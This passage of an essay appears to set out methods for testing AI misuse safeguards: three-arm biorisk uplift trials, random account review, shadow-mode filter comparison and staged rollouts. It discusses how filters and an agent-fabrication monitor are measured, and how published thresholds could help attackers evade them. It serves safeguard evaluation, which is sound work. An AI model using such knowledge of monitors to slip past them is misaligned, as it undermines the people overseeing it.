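The internet group may use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants may use a commercial AI after hours, especially if they can win a bonus. If a fifth of the internet group did this and succeeded 15% of the time, the group's success rate would rise from 5% to 7%. If the group using the safeguarded AI succeeded 10% of the time, its success rate would then be 3 points above the internet group's instead of 5. Participants should therefore work on supervised computers that block AI tools and record what they do.

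Participants will know whether they have an AI, but the developer can hide which version they have by giving both AI groups the same chat window and not mentioning the safeguard. Some will guess from the refusals, so the researchers should ask participants at the end which version they think they had. The people who judge the finished work should see participants identified only by code numbers.

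The two AI groups must also use the same model, with only the safeguard removed from one. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested filters added to biology assistants, using matched questions that were either harmless or open to misuse. Two of six combinations of model and filter passed a test fixed in advance. Both used Claude Opus, which without a filter refused the riskier questions 55.3 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. One filter reduced this gap by 4.3 points and the other didn't change it. Anyone who looked only at the final refusals would have credited the filters with the model's own refusals.

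Mahato then tried the same two combinations on 104 new pairs of questions. Both combinations still treated risky questions more strictly than harmless ones, but the upper limits for how often they interfered with harmless questions were 52% and 41%, above the 20% that the plan allowed. A three-arm trial should likewise measure how often the safeguard interferes with permitted work, because otherwise a filter that refused everything would pass.

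### What the two plans fix in advance

| | Account monitoring | Three-arm trial |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Hit rate among accounts in use during one month | Share of people who complete the task within eight weeks |
| Blinding | Reviewers see neither the flag nor the score | Judges see only code numbers, and both AI groups have the same chat window |
| Exclusions | Accounts of the company's staff and red team | People who show before assignment that they can already do the task |
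| Stopping rule | Review all 12,000 accounts, whatever turns up early | Enrol the planned number and stop early only for safety |
| Failure | The whole interval is below the required hit rate, such as 80% | The interval for safeguarded AI minus internet reaches 5 points or more |

An inconclusive result counts as failure only in the three-arm trial, because that trial is meant to justify a release and the developer should bear the burden of proof. The monitor is already running, and a wide confidence interval is not a good reason to switch it off. The three-arm trial also can't justify a release if people using the unguarded AI do no better than people using only the internet, because even a useless safeguard would then have appeared to work.

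People who drop out or break the rules should stay in the main analysis, in the group the computer assigned them to. Rule-breaking can make the groups look alike, so the researchers should also report the result for those who followed the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring compliance and using a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. The stricter level would raise the required sample from 137 people per arm to about 233.

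### Running a new filter silently

To see how a new filter performs on ordinary traffic, which laboratory tests with volunteers can't show, a company can run it alongside the old one. Both filters score every request, but only the old one can block anything, so users keep the protection they had. Engineers call this shadow mode, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for most safety-critical network systems before any real traffic depends on the new version.

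The old filter serves as the control, and the comparison is precise because both filters see the same requests. Suppose they score 10 million requests, and reviewers who don't know which filter flagged what examine those on which the two disagree:

| | Requests | Harmful, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the old filter | 4,000 | 100 |
| Flagged only by the new filter | 2,000 | 300 |

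Switching to the new filter would catch 200 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse 2,200 fewer harmless ones. For this comparison, the reviewers can ignore the millions of requests on which the filters agree, since the switch wouldn't change how those are handled. To learn either filter's hit rate, they would also have to sample the requests that both let through.

Silent running can't show how attackers respond to a filter, because a filter that never blocks anything gives them nothing to respond to. It also can't test the new filter on what would have followed a request that the old filter blocked.

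One published example is Anthropic's month-long test of its latest classifiers on Claude traffic, in which the refusal rate was 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also reported that the system's first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that uses more compute. These figures help estimate cost and inconvenience, but they don't show how many of the flagged requests were harmful.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a smaller case, a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first day in shadow mode, one rule mistook repeated star ratings for made-up text. The developers fixed the rule that day, before the registered test period began, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. Before reading the data, they had also decided which days to exclude. The shadow run exposed a false alarm that would otherwise have recurred daily. But 26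 days without an alarm is weak evidence that the monitor detects fabrication, because there may have been none to detect.

### Releasing a filter in random order

After a silent run, the company can release the new filter to a random 5% of accounts, then to 20%, 50% and finally everyone. Until then, the accounts still waiting are the control group. Nobody loses protection if the new filter is added to the old one. If it replaces the old one, the silent run should show that it catches at least as much.

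Reviewers should judge random samples from both groups without knowing which is which, because counting what each filter blocks would be as poor an outcome measure as counting referrals at an airport. If 0.1% of waiting accounts belong to people who misuse the AI successfully and the new filter halves that share, detecting the difference takes about 47,000 accounts per group. The company should assign accounts that share a payment card or employer to the same group. Otherwise, someone blocked on one account could switch to one in the other group.

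AI developers do not seem to have published a trial that randomised the release of a safeguard. Online platforms offer some close examples. Meta's *integrity holdouts* describes how the company delays action for up to seven days on a small share of the content that breaks its rules, and compares this content with what it acts on immediately. It never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation. This creates a control group, but only by temporarily removing protection. Meta also doesn't mention random selection in its description. If staff tended to exempt milder posts, the comparison would be unfair.

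Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used regression discontinuity to get a control group without exempting anyone from moderation. They studied 412 million Facebook comments. An automated system scores each comment and is more likely to act on those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the moderation. The researchers concluded that moderation made people follow the rules more closely. An AI company could compare requests just above and just below its filter's threshold in the same way, although the result would apply only to borderline cases.

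A trial can also add protection for some people instead of removing it from others. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) recruited people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group. The control group saw what it would have seen anyway.

### Which objections stand?

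Critics can reasonably doubt that performance on harmless tasks predicts performance on dangerous ones. The choice of task also affects the result. In one study from the survey of past studies, 57 novices worked on biology tasks at a computer, and AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. In the laboratory trial, which used AI models from about the same time, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI than without it. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could therefore choose laboratory tasks.

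The best reply is to have outside experts choose several tasks in advance, including at least one on which AI is known to help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also urges funders to support research on whether stand-in tasks are valid. Such research is limited because nobody can ethically compare these tasks with real attempts to build a weapon. The objection therefore still applies to treating a pass as proof of safety. It is weaker when a safeguard fails the trial, because a filter that novices can bypass on a harmless task would probably fail on a dangerous one too.

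Models also change quickly. If a trial takes eight weeks to run and months to plan and analyse, the company may have replaced the model by the time the results are ready. Paskov and colleagues report that a model can even change during a trial. Researchers can prevent this by using one fixed version throughout, provided that the company keeps it available. Mahato planned to repeat the tests with a model from another provider, but that model became unavailable before data collection began.

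A trial's result can go out of date even if the version tested stays the same. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that a deployed classifier's verdicts get worse as usage changes and attackers adapt. This is a minor problem for the account review, which the company can repeat every month, but a much bigger one for the three-arm trial, which is too expensive to repeat for every release. A pass should therefore have an expiry date, and it should lapse early if a new model does much better on the task without its safeguard.

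Lack of consent is a problem when a company experiments on its users, though not in the three-arm trial, where everyone volunteers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite ethical difficulties as one reason randomised trials of moderation are hard, since leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up content that may harm others. This is a sound objection to holdouts of seriously harmful content, but a much weaker one to a staged release, because companies already introduce new filters gradually without asking anyone, and randomising the order adds no danger.

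The account review is harder to defend, because reviewers would read the conversations of nearly 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Letting users opt out would make the estimate unreliable, because violators would be the first to do so. The company can remove names, limit what reviewers see, and state in its terms that it does random checks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends a formal ethics review for uplift trials even where the law doesn't require one, and the same rule would be sensible here. Users would still lose some privacy, which is a good reason not to review 100,000 accounts when 10,000 would answer the question.

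Finally, published results may help attackers. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Working attacks, exact thresholds and the checklist of suspicious behaviour could help attackers. A company can give those to a government institute and publish the design, the sample sizes and whether the safeguard met its target. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes secure registries for such details.

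Companies sometimes withhold much more than that. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk-control model in commercial use that recovered a number of good users equal to 20% of an older system's false alarms. It omits the exact thresholds, volumes and confidence intervals for compliance reasons. Keeping the thresholds secret makes the system harder to evade, but omitting the confidence intervals doesn't, and without them outsiders can't judge whether the improvement was more than chance.
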